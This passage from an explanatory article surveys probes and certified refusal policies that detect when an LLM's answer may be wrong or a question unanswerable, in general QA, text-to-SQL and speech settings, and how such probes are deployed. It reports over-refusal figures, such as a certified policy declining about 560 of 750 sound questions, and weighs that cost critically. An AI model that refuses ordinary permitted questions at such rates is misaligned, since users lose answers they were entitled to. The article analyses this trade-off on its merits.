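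The comparison uses very few questions: 0.75 is 12 correct answers out of 16, and 0.31 is 5 out of 16. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the Llama data, the two-threshold policy was certified in 68 and kept 0.59 of the correct answers on average. It also met both limits on only two of the five models in the main test, while an answerability threshold alone met them on three. The results support using both signals but don't establish that separate thresholds are the best way to combine them. Unlike the combined score, separate thresholds do show which problem caused a refusal.

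The certificate also doesn't guarantee that most of the answers users see are right. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Out of 1,000 such questions, the policy would give users about 315 of the 420 correct answers. If it let wrong answers through at the observed rate of 17%, it would also give them about 97 of the 580 wrong ones, so roughly 24% of the answers they saw would be wrong. If that rate were at its upper bound of 38%, about 41% would be wrong.

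Anyone who wants to limit that share directly faces a minimum refusal rate, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives as

share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

where μ is the model's error rate and α is the largest acceptable share of wrong answers among those it gives. With Llama's error rate of 58% and a limit of 10%, the system has to decline at least 53% of answerable questions. Even a perfect detector can't do better, because the model doesn't have enough correct answers to give.

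On CREPE, where the probe is weaker, a certified refusal policy rejects many sound questions. Wagner set a limit of answering at most 15% of questions with false presuppositions, and the probe met it on four of the five models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the policy answered only 8% of those questions in the final test, but it answered only 25% of the sound ones. If a quarter of 1,000 questions had false presuppositions, it would decline about 560 sound questions. With a probe this weak, it makes more sense for a flag to trigger a premise check than a refusal.

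### What the certificates assume

The binomial bound assumes that the certification questions are a random sample of the questions the system will receive later. The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can change, because each limit applies within one group, but the questions within each group have to stay similar. A certificate based on SelfAware's philosophical questions gives little assurance about how the system will handle a question asking for the name of East Germany's chancellor.

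Wagner's 100 random splits don't test this assumption, because every split uses the same dataset. Kotte tested it on six open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, using thresholds on confidence scores instead of probes. Thresholds chosen on one dataset exceeded a 10% error limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another, and the operator could not have predicted this from the original certificate. These transfers were hard, since the models got 40% to 84% of the new tasks wrong and would have had to decline at least a third of the inputs to meet the limit.

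Kotte also tested a monitor that receives a correctness label for every input and withholds answers whenever it can't confirm that the error rate is within the limit. It stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers. To supply the labels, an operator would need to keep checking the inputs the system declined as well as those it answered.

The certificate also depends on correct labels. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. They set a 10% limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions. The certification labels came from running each query on one database, where a wrong query can happen to return the right table. When two SQL experts judged the answers from two 32-billion-parameter models, the wrong-answer rates were 20.0% and 17.2%.

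### Refusing database questions before writing a query

Refusals are especially important in text-to-SQL systems, because a query based on a misreading of the question can still run and return a plausible table. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a probe that predicts whether a question is answerable before the model writes any SQL. They count ambiguous and subjective questions as unanswerable, along with those that need data the database doesn't have.

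The model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B, reads the question together with the schema, a description of the database's tables and columns. The schema is usually much longer than the question, and the only sign that the question is unanswerable may be one missing column. The probe therefore passes the hidden states of all tokens at a middle layer through a small transformer with 19 million parameters. This network learns to give less weight to irrelevant parts of the schema, then averages the result into one probability that the question is answerable. If that probability is below the threshold, the system refuses.

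Ren and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of four benchmarks, three on SQL and one on reading comprehension. The probes' average F1 was 88.5 on Llama and 88.8 on Qwen, compared with 82.9 and 84.6 for the best earlier methods. DeepSeek-Chat, a commercial model, scored 83.2 when asked whether each question was answerable, without any training for the task. The probes' gain over asking a strong model is therefore about five points, measured on test sets of only 300 questions each.

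A linear probe scored 70.4 on TriageSQL, one of the benchmarks, against 87.1 for the full design. If the two classes were equally common, the linear probe barely beat flagging every question, which would score about 67. Ren and colleagues conclude that detecting these questions requires a nonlinear probe. Averaging over a long schema may also have hidden the signal, since SAPLMA, a small nonlinear network that reads only the last token, reached 82.6.

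The base-rate problem applies here too. On TriageSQL, the probe had a recall of 99.8% and a precision of 77.2%. If these figures refer to unanswerable questions and the classes were balanced, the probe wrongly refused about 30% of answerable questions. At that rate, if only 10% of a company's questions were unanswerable, about 27% of the probe's refusals would be correct.

The probe adds little delay. On a data-centre graphics card, it added 2 milliseconds to a 52-millisecond pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy needed ten passes. On a consumer card in a live financial system, the whole check took about 467 milliseconds. A new kind of database needs a new probe, which takes about 300 labelled examples and ten minutes to train. The probe still tends to miss near matches, such as a question about revenue when the database has only gross profit.

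### Questions that a recording doesn't answer

In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Qwen2-Audio-7B, which takes a recording and a written question. They used recordings of people reading Wikipedia passages aloud, with 141 questions that could be answered from the recordings and 235 that could not. The model answered 94% of the unanswerable questions. It still answered 70% of them when the prompt told it to say if the recording lacked the information.

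The probe is a linear regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token in layer 16. It predicts what share of ten sampled replies will be wrong, counting any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. Among the unanswerable questions, the probe distinguished those the model would answer from those it would decline with an AUROC of 0.773. Semantic entropy, computed from the same ten replies, scored 0.506, about chance, because the model either answered all ten times or declined all ten times on 92% of these questions.

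The model declined only 25 of the 235 questions, so the 95% interval for the probe's AUROC is wide, from 0.67 to 0.86. The AUROC of 0.773 is also the highest from 16 combinations of layer and token position, so it is biased somewhat upward.

The probe also hasn't been shown to work as a gate, because the researchers trained and tested it only on unanswerable questions. It predicts whether the model will decline one of these questions, but a gate has to distinguish them from answerable ones. They say the probe requires one pass through the model before the model replies, but they give no time in milliseconds and didn't run the gate.

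### Who can use a probe

A probe needs the hidden states of the model it monitors. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get them, and so can a company that runs its own closed model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, covers probes for Google's closed Gemini models, though these detect misuse rather than hallucination. API customers of a closed model receive only its text and sometimes its token probabilities, so they can't probe it. Outside researchers and auditors can't either unless the company gives them access.

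Even with an open-weight model, the software that serves it to many users at once must expose its hidden states for a probe to read them. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* reports that vLLM, a popular serving program, can save them from chosen layers since version 0.18. Saving four layers of Qwen3-8B for an 8,000-token prompt takes 268 megabytes, but a probe that reads one layer at the last prompt token needs only about 8 kilobytes of that.

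*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library from the company Wrynx that runs probes while a model is serving users. A probe can run inline, where the model waits for its result and the system can stop the reply, or in the background, where it adds no delay but only records problems. The operator also has to choose whether a reply should continue unchecked or stop, perhaps needlessly, when an inline probe takes too long. Because vLLM processes many requests together, waiting for one probe can delay other users' replies. A reply also usually runs at least one token past the point where the probe flagged it.

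API customers can still run an observer model on the finished text. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven observers, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest, and found that their AUROCs differed by at most 0.023, so a small observer may be enough. The observer's pass through the text takes most of the time, since the linear probe that Rathmayr and colleagues used adds less than half a millisecond.

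A small open-weight model could also process only the question, before the customer sends it to the closed model. Because answerability depends only on the question, a probe on the small model could flag a false presupposition no matter which system will answer the question. The probe couldn't show whether the closed model can correctly answer a question that has no false presupposition.
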